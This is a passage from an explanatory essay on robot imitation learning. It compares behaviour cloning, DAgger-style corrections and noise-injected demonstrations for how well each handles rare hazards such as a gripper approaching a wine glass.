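Simchowitz and colleagues give a better argument for demonstrations themselves. Their lower bounds rely on recordings that follow a narrow path, like those of the driver who reverses a trailer in a perfectly straight line. A driver who weaves a little has to correct the trailer, and those corrections show which way to steer.

The corresponding theorem requires the demonstrated states at each step after the first to be "well spread". They must have a smoothly varying probability density over some bounded region without holes or dents, and only a small share $\eta$ of them may lie outside the region or close to its edge. The expert must keep the system stable in closed loop, though the robot may be unstable if left alone. The expert's policy and the learned one must both be smooth and deterministic. If the summed training error $E$ is below a certain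 threshold, the extra error in operation is at most

$$K\,T\,\big(E + \sqrt{\eta}\big)$$

where $K$ depends on the number of dimensions, the smoothness of the policies and the stability of the expert's loop, but not on the horizon. Over 250 steps, the factor that comes from the horizon is 250, compared with about 200,000 in the exponential lower bound.

Roughly, this works because a smooth policy with a small average error over a region filled with demonstrations can't have a large error far from the region's edge. After a small slip, the robot is still in a state where the policy acts approximately as the expert would. However, the square root magnifies the effect of states near the edge. If they make up 1% of the demonstrated states, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is already 0.1.

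Demonstrations vary somewhat without deliberate effort, since operators' hands shake and objects start in different positions. Simchowitz and colleagues mention adding random noise to the expert's actions as another source of variation. Demonstrations spread 20 millimetres around the usual path could teach a policy to correct the early part of a drift toward the wine glass, but they would not include the glass lying on its side. The stability condition fails there too, because a tipped glass doesn't right itself when the gripper returns to its path.

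### When the demonstrator is rarely near a collision

Spencer and colleagues ask what happens if demonstrators do get into bad states, but very rarely. They describe three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and they advise collecting as much data as possible and allowing a sufficiently broad class of policies. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy and also reaches states that the expert never visits, so the quadratic bound is the best available without further help from the expert.

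The middle regime also has an expert that the learner can't represent exactly, but this expert visits every state the learner will reach. The density ratio, meaning how much more often the learned policy visits a state than the expert does, therefore has a finite maximum $C$. Let $u$ be the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

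$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

Suppose the demonstrator is near a collision in 1 of every 100,000 steps and the policy in 1 of every 100. If no other state has a higher ratio, $C = 1{,}000$. If the policy chose wrongly in every near-collision state, this would add only 0.00001 to the error rate that engineers measure on the demonstrator's states. But the robot would take an average of 2.5 wrong actions near a collision in each 250-step run.

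The next table uses $T = 250$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, the value of $u$ when the cost is the number of wrong actions. Throughout the table, the policy is near a collision in 1% of steps.

| Demonstrator near a collision | $C$ | $TCu\epsilon$ | Bound on extra wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | infinite | infinite | 62.5 |
| 1 step in 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 62.5 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
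| 1 step in 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A finite ratio is therefore not enough, because the first term only helps when $Cu$ is below $T$. At 1 step in 100,000, the guarantee is no better than if the demonstrator had never come near a collision. Harm that can't be undone makes this worse. If a broken glass counts as a cost at every remaining step, $u$ can be close to $T$, and the first term then gives practically no improvement for any $C$.

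Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is fairly common in practice, and propose a method for it that needs no new demonstrations. The method runs the policy in a simulator to find which states it visits, then gives those states more weight in training wherever they occur in the recordings. In the example, a near-collision step would get 1,000 times its usual weight. If the estimated weights are accurate, $C$ disappears from the bound. But the method can only reweight steps that were recorded. Fifty demonstrations of 250 steps contain 0.125 near-collision steps on average, so most datasets of that size would have none, even though the demonstrator's true rate is not zero.

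### More of the same

The word "scale" covers at least three changes: more recordings made in the same way, recordings from more varied situations, and larger pretrained models. Each affects a robot's ability to handle hazards differently.

If episodes are all collected in the same way and a hazard appears in each with probability $p$, then $n$ episodes contain $np$ examples on average, and the chance that they contain none is about $e^{-np}$. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, a dataset the size of DROID's 76,000 successful episodes would contain 0.76 examples on average and have a 47% chance of containing none. Ten times as much data would contain about 8. If the collection procedure rules the hazard out, $p$ is zero, and collecting more episodes in the same way adds no examples.

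Very large datasets can still include rare events. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports pretraining a model on more than a million hours of first-person human video. That is over 200 million stretches of 17 seconds, the average length of a DROID episode. An event that happens in one stretch in a million would appear about 200 times. Slips and small bumps are surely more common than that, so quantity alone may be enough to provide examples of them.

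The relevant probability, $p$, is the chance that an episode adds a *usable* example to the data, and it is the product of several factors. Suppose a load slips in 1 episode of 1,000, curators keep 1 in 10 of those episodes, and half of the kept ones show a response worth copying. Then $p$ is 1 in 20,000, and 76,000 episodes yield about 4 usable examples. Keeping every episode with a slip would raise this to about 38, the same gain as collecting ten times as many episodes. It would also add about 38 bad responses, which plain cloning would copy.

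(Measurements of what added demonstrations do for success rates come later. The calculation only concerns whether the data contain an example at all.)

### More variety

Varying the conditions of collection can raise $p$, the chance that an episode contains a given hazard. Heavier loads, wet handles and crowded shelves make slips and near-collisions more likely. If they raise $p$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 76,000 episodes contain about 76 examples, and collecting that many at the original rate would take a hundred times as many episodes. But the variation has to affect the hazard in question. Recordings from a hundred new kitchens still contain no people if nobody is allowed to enter the camera's view.

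Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, attributes the success of language models partly to the variety of their training data. Once developers had removed duplicates, almost every additional web page contained something new, so adding pages also added variety. Another recording of a robot handling the same mug at the same table adds much less. Vedder favours scaling up imitation but expects reinforcement learning in simulation to follow it, so even this enthusiastic case for demonstrations doesn't rely on them alone.

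The companies' public reasons mix quantity and variety. Xiaomi (2026), which trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 kinds of setting, cites the experience with language and vision, where "capability tracks data, parameters, and compute". Generalist, which also builds robot models, emphasizes variety more. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) presents a model trained on 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces and concludes that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume". The published comparison supports this only weakly, because the prediction errors of the eight data mixtures it covers differ by less than 5% and it doesn't give the amount of data in each.

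Generalist records everyday work because, as its essay *physical commonsense* points out, ordinary handling is full of small corrections and recoveries, such as setting down a heavy object that has begun to slip. The base model of Generalist's *GEN-1*, released in April 2026, learned from half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, with no robot data. Someone who packs boxes all day wearing such a device will fumble now and then, and the data will show how a competent person responds. In such recordings, $p$ is likely to be much higher than in short teleoperated episodes that inspectors have cleaned.

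The reported behaviour fits this account. If a bump leaves GEN-1 with a poor grip on a washer, it may set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot to turn it, or use the other hand. Generalist also lists reaching for falling objects among the behaviours that emerged without specific training, and warns that such behaviours can be a liability. The warning seems worth taking seriously, since a robot that lunges after a falling knife may be more dangerous than one that lets it drop.

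It is less clear where the recoveries come from. In April, Generalist described them as "well outside the training distribution". By August, Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, attributed the successor model's abilities to the repetitions, mistakes and recoveries that occur naturally in large-scale human data. Both accounts may be true if "training distribution" meant the roughly one hour of robot data used for each task. If people demonstrated the recoveries, collecting data from varied work is a way to raise $p$, but if the model generalised without such demonstrations, $np$ is the wrong thing to count. GEN-1's training also included reinforcement learning and human guidance, so we can't tell from its 99% average success rate on several tasks what demonstrations achieve alone.

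Generalisation is the best reply to the $np$ argument, because hazards come in many kinds. If there are 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a million per episode, a collection of 76,000 episodes will contain about 76 hazards, so more than 900 kinds will never appear. No feasible collection will cover every kind, so a policy has to handle most kinds using its experience with others.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, claims that this begins once a model can recombine what it has learned. After that, he says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data". The company's example is an air fryer that appeared in only two relevant training episodes, one of which just showed a robot pushing it closed. In separate work, Physical Intelligence found that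 robots could handle situations that appeared only in recordings of people, without any special mechanism for the transfer.

These results are impressive, but operating an air fryer recombines actions that are common in demonstrations, such as grasping, pulling and placing. If the demonstrators never had to stop, the data may contain no similar actions that a policy could recombine to stop at once when a hand appears in the arm's path. A policy trained on demonstrations in which arms halt for many other reasons would have a better chance.

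### Larger pretrained models

A larger model doesn't change $np$, but it may need fewer examples. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, using the same demonstrations and the same design for the part that produces actions. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded in 87.8% of runs after 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 85.6% after 50. When the objects or scenes were changed without retraining, the largest model succeeded in 45.1% of runs and the smaller ones in at most 31.3%. On a real robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, and a small model did so in 4 of 10.

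Pretraining on web images and text can supply knowledge about hazards, since the web contains many pictures of hands, knives and broken glass. In ScaleVLA, however, the pretrained model is frozen, and a separate network learns from robot demonstrations how to turn its output into motion. Even if the pretrained model recognises a hand over the table, the action network won't have learned to slow the arm in response unless a demonstration linked the hand to slowing down. Better representations make it more likely that a response learned in one situation carries over to a similar one, but some demonstration has to contain the response. The experiments measured task success, so they don't show whether responses to hazards carry over in this way.

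Larger models also take longer to compute actions. In one simulated test, the largest model took a median of 216 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, compared with 115 for a small one. An arm that keeps moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 11 centimetres while the largest model computes and 6 while the small one does, in addition to the distance it travels while finishing the current chunk.

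A robot can also draw on web knowledge by having a general-purpose model generate its actions. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which one such model, GPT-6 Astra, did this and improved the actions through physical feedback. This ability seems to come mostly from the model's broad pretraining. Such a model could reason that a person is standing too close and decide not to start a motion, without any demonstration of that decision. But repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly, so this approach is more promising when a person is already standing beside the table than when a mug has started to slip.

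## The case for corrections on states the policy reaches itself

Anyone who plans demonstrations has to guess which situations the robot will get into. Once a policy is trained, engineers can instead run it, see which states it reaches by itself, and have an expert supply the right actions for those states. These recorded expert actions are called corrective data.

### DAgger step by step

The best-known way to collect such data is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from the 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues. It works in rounds:

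1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on the recordings gives a first policy.
2. The robot attempts the task. At every step a random draw decides who controls it: the expert with probability $\beta$, the policy with probability $1-\beta$.
3. For every state in the run, the expert states which action would have been right there, whether or not the robot carried it out.
4. The engineers add these pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier data.
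5. They train a new policy on the whole collection, lower $\beta$, and go back to step 2.

After the last round they keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The mixing parameter $\beta$ makes early runs safer while the policy is still poor. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* stresses that control switches between the expert and the policy, and that their commands are not averaged. Averaging a swerve to the left of the wine glass with a swerve to the right would send the robot straight into it. Ross and colleagues only require the average of $\beta$ over all rounds to approach zero. In their simplest version, which often worked best, the expert has control only in the first round.

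Suppose the gripper drifts to within 15 millimetres of the glass. The expert labels that state with a motion away from the glass, but the policy is in control and continues to 10 millimetres, then to contact. The expert labels those states too, so the next policy trains on examples at every distance. Collecting all of these examples requires letting the run continue until the gripper touches the glass, so few people would do it with real glass.

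### What one wrong action costs

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning uses the error rate on the expert's states. DAgger lets engineers measure and reduce the error rate on the states that the learned policy visits. If $\epsilon$ now stands for that rate, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is again the highest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert then takes over.

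The proof compares runs in which the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest, from $t=0$ (all expert) to $t=T$ (all policy). Moving the handover one step later gives the policy one more action to choose. That action is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and a wrong action worsens the result by at most $u$. All $T$ moves together therefore worsen the result by at most $uT\epsilon$ on average.

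The bound then depends on $u$. Suppose a task has 250 steps and the policy's error rate is 0.001. If the expert can undo any mistake within about 5 steps, each with a cost of 1, then $u$ is about 5 and the policy's extra cost is at most about 1.25. But the expert can't undo a broken glass, so $u$ can be close to 250. The bound is then about 62.5, no better than for plain cloning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this worst case.

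The difficulty remains even if a collision is counted only once, however long the run continues. $u$ is then the largest increase in the probability of a collision that one wrong action can cause. This increase is close to zero when the gripper is half a metre from the glass and close to 1 when it is 2 millimetres away. The theorem uses the maximum over all states the policy reaches, so one dangerous state is enough to make $u$ large. However, the step in the proof just before this maximum is an exact equation, in which each mistake adds only the increase it causes in its own state. A policy whose mistakes happen far from anything fragile is therefore much safer than the bound suggests.

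DAgger's full guarantee also requires that some policy in the chosen class match the expert's labels on all the collected states and, with only a few runs per round, that the number of rounds grow with $u^2T^2$. Recent robot projects use three to ten rounds (three in the table-leg test by Zeng and colleagues), so the theorem explains why the method should work but doesn't guarantee that it will for any particular robot.

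### Falling off a floating track

The original experiments used video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues chose a track that floats in space and counted the kart's falls per lap. A human expert steered with a joystick, and a linear model learned to steer from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 rounds it never did. Training on more laps driven by the expert did not help, because most of those laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

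In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned policy often got stuck right up against them. Running the policy by itself produced these stuck states, the expert labelled them, and later policies learned to get free.

The game results are good evidence for corrections, but mistakes in the games had minor consequences. A kart that fell off the track reappeared in the middle of it, so $u$ was small and the learner could fall as often as training required.

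### Letting a person take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with using DAgger on a real machine. A half-trained policy controls the machine during data collection, and people label badly when their actions have no effect. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response, or feels one only at random moments, starts to steer differently, as if the car were responding with a delay.

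The proposed solution is a human-gated version in which the policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes full control, returns the car to a safe state and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested a human-gated version of DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and the human-gated version had none. The researchers warn that the on-vehicle data are too limited for firm conclusions, since each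 policy drove only five obstacle layouts.

Human gating has since become common for robot arms. *Recova* (2026) reports that corrections raised the average success rate on its tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) calls corrections crucial for folding boxes, where its policy reached only 24% without them.

The situations recorded in takeovers depend on why people step in. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and collected about 40,000 steps of human control. On average, the robot's action just before a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. People instead intervened after its recent progress had stalled or reversed. Their corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. Progress was measured by task completion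 and nothing could break in the simulator, so people might well be quicker to stop a real arm heading for a glass. But a collection of takeovers may consist mostly of cases where the robot got stuck, with few where it was about to do harm.

### When the software decides

Human gating requires someone to watch every run. In robot-gated versions, software determines when to call the expert. Gammelli and colleagues give the general scheme, in which the expert takes over when an estimate of the policy's confidence falls below a threshold.

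The versions differ mainly in what they estimate. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help in states that are new or risky. According to Gao and colleagues, it judges novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree, and risk by the estimated probability of completing the task. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses reachability analysis, which calculates the states the system can reach. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model to predict when a human would intervene, on the grounds that uncertainty estimates fluctuate during training and may not match human judgement.

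*AutoIntervene* (2026) automates the handover in both directions and returns control to the policy once the robot is back in a state the demonstrations cover. After two rounds on seven tasks, it had a higher average success rate than manual switching. It also outperformed adding more full demonstrations, with about 74% less new recorded time.

Disagreement between policies measures how unfamiliar a state is, and an unfamiliar state can be harmless, such as a sponge lying at an odd angle. Kelly and colleagues expect unfamiliarity and danger to overlap because experts avoid risky regions when they can, and they provide some evidence. They calculated how much several copies of the policy disagreed at the moments when people had taken over, and used the average from the later takeovers as a threshold. They then started the finished policy in simulated states close behind the obstacle cars. It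 had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre from states below the threshold and about 7.5 from states above it.

Asking for help also takes time. If a remote operator needs one second to understand the scene and react, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre before the operator responds. A robot that requests help near a fragile object or a person should therefore stop first, but stopping is not always safe, for example when the robot is holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

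### Recover, then correct

An operator who takes over from a robot usually tries to get on with the task. Hu and colleagues argue that this wastes an opportunity, and their method RaC (September 2025) gives operators two rules to follow instead. They first train a policy on full demonstrations, then run it and have an operator intervene under these rules when failure looks imminent.

The first rule is to recover and then correct. For example, if a shirt collar has missed the hanger, the operator pulls the hanger back to a familiar position and inserts it again. The software shows which states are familiar by overlaying the camera image with a map of where the grippers were in the original demonstrations.

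The second rule is to end the episode after the intervention. If the run continued, later steps would start from states the operator helped produce, which the policy might never reach by itself.

Hu and colleagues reason that backing off is easier to learn than finishing a delicate step, because the robot can back off to many acceptable positions, while the collar goes onto the hanger in only a few ways. A policy that can back off can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, allowing up to three attempts raises the chance of success to 94%.

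When an attempt can cause damage, each retry adds risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking something, an average of about 1.6 attempts per run raises the chance of breakage from 1% to about 1.6%.

In RaC's main result, a two-armed robot trained on 5 hours of data successfully hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of data. With 60 trials, the uncertainty on the 78.3% runs from roughly 66% to 87%, so the two success rates are practically equal, and the important difference is the amount of data.

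That difference is hard to interpret because the set-ups also differ. Hu and colleagues copied the shirts, hanger and rack, but used other robot arms, another training method and a larger policy. They estimated the 89 hours themselves by assuming one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations. Their estimate leaves out another 3,313 demonstrations, of a messier version of the task, that the earlier policy had also trained on. RaC, in turn, trains on runs that the policy completes unaided and does not count them as human-collected data, although someone has to watch them.

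Comparisons on the same robot give a better estimate of what the method itself contributes than the 18-fold difference between 5 and 89 hours. On the shirt task, RaC needed at most half as much human-collected data as full demonstrations to reach the same performance. It also did better than ordinary human-gated corrections on all three real tasks, which included sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. Ordinary corrections did better than the same amount of full demonstrations.

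A simulated assembly task helps to explain the gain. When operators intervened without the first rule, they recorded 3 to 10 times as many correction frames as recovery frames, an imbalance similar to the one in the DROID audit. With the rule, the ratio was between 1 and 2. Ending the episode after the intervention also helped. In one run by a policy trained only on full demonstrations, the arms kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success.

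### The same budget spent two ways

*DreamVLA* (2026) tests more cleanly whether the gain comes from corrections or just from more data. It trained policies for a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks. One version started with 200 expert trajectories and reached a total of 800 after three DAgger rounds. The other used 800 successful expert trajectories with no corrections.

| Task | 200 expert trajectories | 800 expert trajectories | 800 including three DAgger rounds |
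|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| 2 | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| 3 | 59% | 57% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the differences of 6 and 12 points on the second and third tasks could be chance. Chance cannot explain the results on the other two tasks, where quadrupling the expert data did not help but the corrections turned a policy that always failed into one that sometimes or often succeeded.

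This is strong evidence that corrective data can teach a policy things that additional clean demonstrations do not. However, it concerns how well the policy performs the task, not how it handles hazards.

### What a timely takeover removes from the record

An attentive operator takes over when the gripper is, say, 20 millimetres from the glass and moves the gripper away, so the recorded actions begin at 20 millimetres and lead outward. Because the operator intervenes this early, the data from repeated takeovers include many examples at 20 to 50 millimetres and almost none at 5.

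Curators often remove the approach to the hazard as well, since plain cloning would copy the mistakes that led there. *DeMaVLA* (2026) records expert data only while the person has control. *I3L* (2026) marks the 15 frames before each takeover and trains only on the original demonstrations and the corrections. *Learning to Fold* (2026) reduces the weight of the last 5 seconds to zero. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the actions that led to a failure as expert supervision.

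In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot would otherwise fail or cross a safety boundary, and selects a point from the last 5 seconds of its motion to go back to. If the correction starts from there, even the near miss is absent from the training data.

Human gating also breaks an assumption of the DAgger guarantee. The expert's share of control is supposed to shrink toward zero so that the data come from the policy's own states. In a gated system it may shrink overall, but in dangerous states it stays at 100% for as long as the supervisor is attentive. Once the robot works without a supervisor, it will go on from 20 millimetres to 5 whenever it fails to turn back, and at that point it has hardly more relevant experience than a policy trained on clean demonstrations. The collision rates that Kelly and colleagues measured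 fit this concern, because their policy still did badly from unfamiliar states after all the corrections. (Some of those states may also have been harder for any driver.)

The expert can instead intervene later, but this means letting an unsafe policy run. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied this in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid. If an expert takes over just before a vehicle hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid the tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the road. Late interventions were less effective overall as training data. Some delays were accidental, because the expert was slow or waited to see whether the vehicle would correct itself, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

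Kelly and colleagues exclude tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. A dropped load is often such a case. A mug that slips out of the gripper 30 centimetres above the table lands after a quarter of a second, before an operator could take control, so the takeover begins with the mug already on its side or in pieces. With the original DAgger, an expert could label the moments of slipping afterwards from the recording, but the robot would have to drop the mug first, and the expert would have to judge the right grip force without feeling the mug.

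### Why turning back early may be enough

Defenders of corrections can reply that a robot doesn't need to know what to do 5 millimetres from the glass if it reliably turns back at 20. A wrong action at 20 millimetres adds little to the probability of a collision because the expert can still undo it, while the same action at 5 millimetres may be irreversible. Corrections at 20 millimetres therefore reduce errors while there is still time to recover, and keep the robot away from states where there may not be. Zhu and colleagues' finding that prompt interventions taught more than late ones also supports this argument.

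Corrections can also reduce the risk of harm without data from beyond the point where the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor always steps in before harm occurs, then every run that would end in harm without the supervisor is one in which the supervisor would have taken over. The rate of harmful runs without a supervisor therefore cannot be higher than the takeover rate, however badly the policy would act after that point. If corrections bring the takeover rate close to zero, they bring the risk of harm close to zero too.

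This seems to me the best argument for the method, but supporting it takes a lot of evidence. In one *Recova* task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. That is clear progress, but a policy that still needed help in a third of its episodes would get through seven without a takeover about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 needs a takeover, a project would have to observe about 3,000 runs in a row without one. Even at 1 in 1,000, a robot taking 17 seconds per run would need a takeover once or twice in every eight-hour shift, with nobody stepping in.

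Supervisors also make fewer corrections as the policy improves. *DeMaVLA* suggests using the falling takeover rate to decide whether more collection is worthwhile. That makes sense for ordinary failures, which are frequent enough to count, but collection may stop before the first example of a rare hazard appears. Supervisors may also become less attentive. *Recova* reports a later session with four stations running at once, which saves labour but divides the attention on which the case for corrections depends.

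The argument fails altogether if conditions change after collection. The most important change is the arrival of people at the table, which the policy's own errors do not cause. If visitors reach in during 1 of every 10,000 runs, six rounds of 50 runs have a 3% chance of including at least one such event. When a person does appear, the sensible response is often to stop the session, as Kelly and colleagues did when pedestrians or other vehicles entered their test area.

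Even harmless changes in the surroundings can affect a policy. The box-folding project recorded its original demonstrations inside a cage and its corrections without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it responded to this difference. A policy that reacts to a cage may also react to a person, but there is no reason to expect it to slow down without examples of doing so.

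## The case for recording disturbances and staged hazards in advance

Correction methods have to let a policy make errors, with a person standing by, to find out where it goes wrong. Other researchers consider this unnecessary. While an expert demonstrates a task, engineers can deliberately push the robot off the demonstrated path, as a policy's errors would, and record how the expert brings it back. For situations further from the path, such as a collision or a failed grasp, they can stage the situation and record a good response.

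### Disturbing the expert

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first of these ideas, noise injection, to imitation learning. While the operator demonstrates, software adds a random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it, but the dataset keeps the command the operator intended. If the operator moves the gripper 8 millimetres forward and the software adds 3 millimetres to the left, the robot does both, but the dataset records only the forward movement. The operator then sees that the gripper is too far left and steers back, which gives the policy an example of correcting a 3-millimetre error.

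Safety was part of the motive, since the expert, unlike in DAgger, remains in charge throughout.

The noise should resemble the errors the policy will make. Laskey and colleagues train a policy on the first demonstrations, compare its actions with the expert's, and compute

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t e_t^{\top}, \qquad e_t = \hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)$$

This matrix records the size of the errors and their usual directions. If the policy errs mostly sideways, the noise will push mostly sideways. The method then scales the noise up, because a policy running by itself will err more than it does on the expert's states. It requires the policy's predictions but does not run the policy on the robot.

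DART did as well as DAgger on all four simulated figures tested, while plain cloning did worse on two. The most complex figure was a humanoid with 17 controls. During data collection, the disturbed expert earned 5% less reward than an undisturbed one, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less. A reward that low usually means that a humanoid supposed to be walking has fallen over.

Four people then taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, followed by 30 more with each method. Policies trained without disturbances succeeded in 49% of trials, and those trained with them in 79%. Doubling the variance of the noise lowered the success rate to 72%, possibly because people found the robot too hard to steer.

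The method assumes that the expert's action depends only on the robot's current state. People don't quite meet this assumption. Someone who takes a quarter of a second to react is almost four steps behind at DROID's recording rate, so the command recorded just after a disturbance is still a response to an earlier position.

### Why fixed noise can be enough

Laskey and colleagues also tried noise of equal strength in every direction and found that it worked badly. Zhang and colleagues, however, prove that such noise can prevent exponential compounding of errors without repeatedly querying the expert.

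The earlier pair of one-dimensional systems, with multipliers of $+1.05$ and $-1.05$ and identical perfect demonstrations, shows why noise helps. If noise disturbs the expert by 1 millimetre, an expert who cancels the deviation at once will move $-1.05$ millimetres in the first system and $+1.05$ in the second. The learner can identify which system it is in from one such recording.

The theorem requires the expert to keep the robot stable in closed loop, though the robot may be unstable when left alone. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth. Half the demonstrations are undisturbed, and the other half have noise of size $\sigma$, which must stay below a limit set by the smoothness. Then

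$$E_{\text{run}} \le \frac{K\,T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{demo}}$$

Here $E_{\text{demo}}$ is the policy's summed squared error on the mixed demonstrations, and $E_{\text{run}}$ is its summed squared deviation from the expert when the policy runs, with each step's contribution capped at 1. The constant $K$ doesn't depend on the horizon, so the bound grows in proportion to $T$ rather than exponentially. Doubling the noise (within the limit) cuts the bound to a quarter.

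The noise and a policy's errors both affect the robot through its actions, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions in which errors grow fastest. The data don't have to cover directions around the path in which noise hardly moves the robot, because the policy's errors hardly move it in those directions either.

The recording must contain the intended action, not the disturbed one, because otherwise the policy learns to imitate the noise. In a test with a simulated running figure called HalfCheetah, recording the disturbed actions at the highest noise level severely reduced performance, while recording the intended ones improved it. Some demonstrations also have to be undisturbed. With constant noise in many dimensions, the robot is almost never exactly on the ideal path, so a policy could fit all the noisy data perfectly and still act wrongly on the path itself, an error that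 a single undisturbed run would expose.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and a humanoid, in 300-step runs. They collected all the data for their method at once and divided the same number of demonstrations into five rounds for the other two. With strong enough noise, their method did about as well as both on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on the humanoid. They attribute the humanoid result to poor runs by DAgger's early policies and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively.

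The amount of noise probably explains much of the contrast with the 2017 result. Laskey and colleagues fixed the noise's standard deviation at 1 for every control. In the later HalfCheetah experiment, the strongest noise was about 0.4 per control, and half the demonstrations had none.

Noise has risks, however. For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the highest noise level so that falls cut the data to 80% of the possible steps. A real robot carrying a glass can't fall as often as a simulated one. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful when the robot touches things, because a gripper that stops just short of the glass doesn't move it, while one that goes slightly further may knock it over. Noise also works poorly with long action chunks, because the policy must predict responses to disturbances that haven't happened yet.

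### Letting the policy set the noise

Two papers from September 2026 aim to get more from existing recordings. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) addresses how to choose the noise level. Its policy is a diffusion model, which produces actions by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. The policy can therefore produce many different actions for the same observation, and comparing these with the expert's recorded motion shows the directions in which the policy tends to err.

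One method lets the policy and the recorded expert pull on the same simulated robot to estimate how large the errors become when the policy runs. It varies the policy's share of control and extrapolates to where the robot would settle if the policy had full control. It then generates new starting positions no farther from the expert's path than that point. A simple controller computes a smooth motion from each position back to the path, so no expert has to steer a disturbed robot.

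Adding noise to recordings is only partly an alternative to corrections, because the recordings used here were themselves interventions collected while a policy ran. A motion planner acted as the expert and took over when the robot was stuck or about to collide. In a two-dimensional simulation of a three-jointed arm, a policy cloned from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of runs. Five rounds of interventions raised this to 87.3%, or to 89.3% with calibrated noise added. Averaged over all five rounds, the gain from calibrated noise was 2.8 percentage points, about the same as the gain from the best of several fixed noise levels.

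In the second test, which was closer to a real hazard, a simulated arm had to reach a lever in a cramped engine compartment. Most failures were collisions within the first second, and the interventions covered little of that time. After one round of interventions, success was 57.4%, no better than the 58.0% from cloning alone. With calibrated noise, it was 68.8%. In the second round, success was 58.1% without noise and 63.4% with it. The standard errors were four to six points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but noise probably helps by adding variety around moments when an expert hardly has time to intervene.

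### Leaving room to recover

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, need neither new demonstrations nor an expert. Their policy predicts 20 actions at a time. During training, their method, PARS, takes a recorded observation and shifts the robot's joint positions and gripper reading by a random amount, while the description of the surroundings stays the same. It then requires only the last 10 predicted positions to match the demonstration. In symbols, the training loss is

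$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f_\theta(o),\,a\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big([f_\theta(\tilde o)]_{10:20},\,[a]_{10:20}\big)$$

where $o$ is the original observation, $\tilde o$ the shifted one, $a$ the demonstrated actions and $f_\theta$ the policy's prediction. The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second specifies where the robot should be in the later half of the motion but leaves it free to choose how to get there. Ordinary noise augmentation asks for the original actions at all 20 steps, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the shift.

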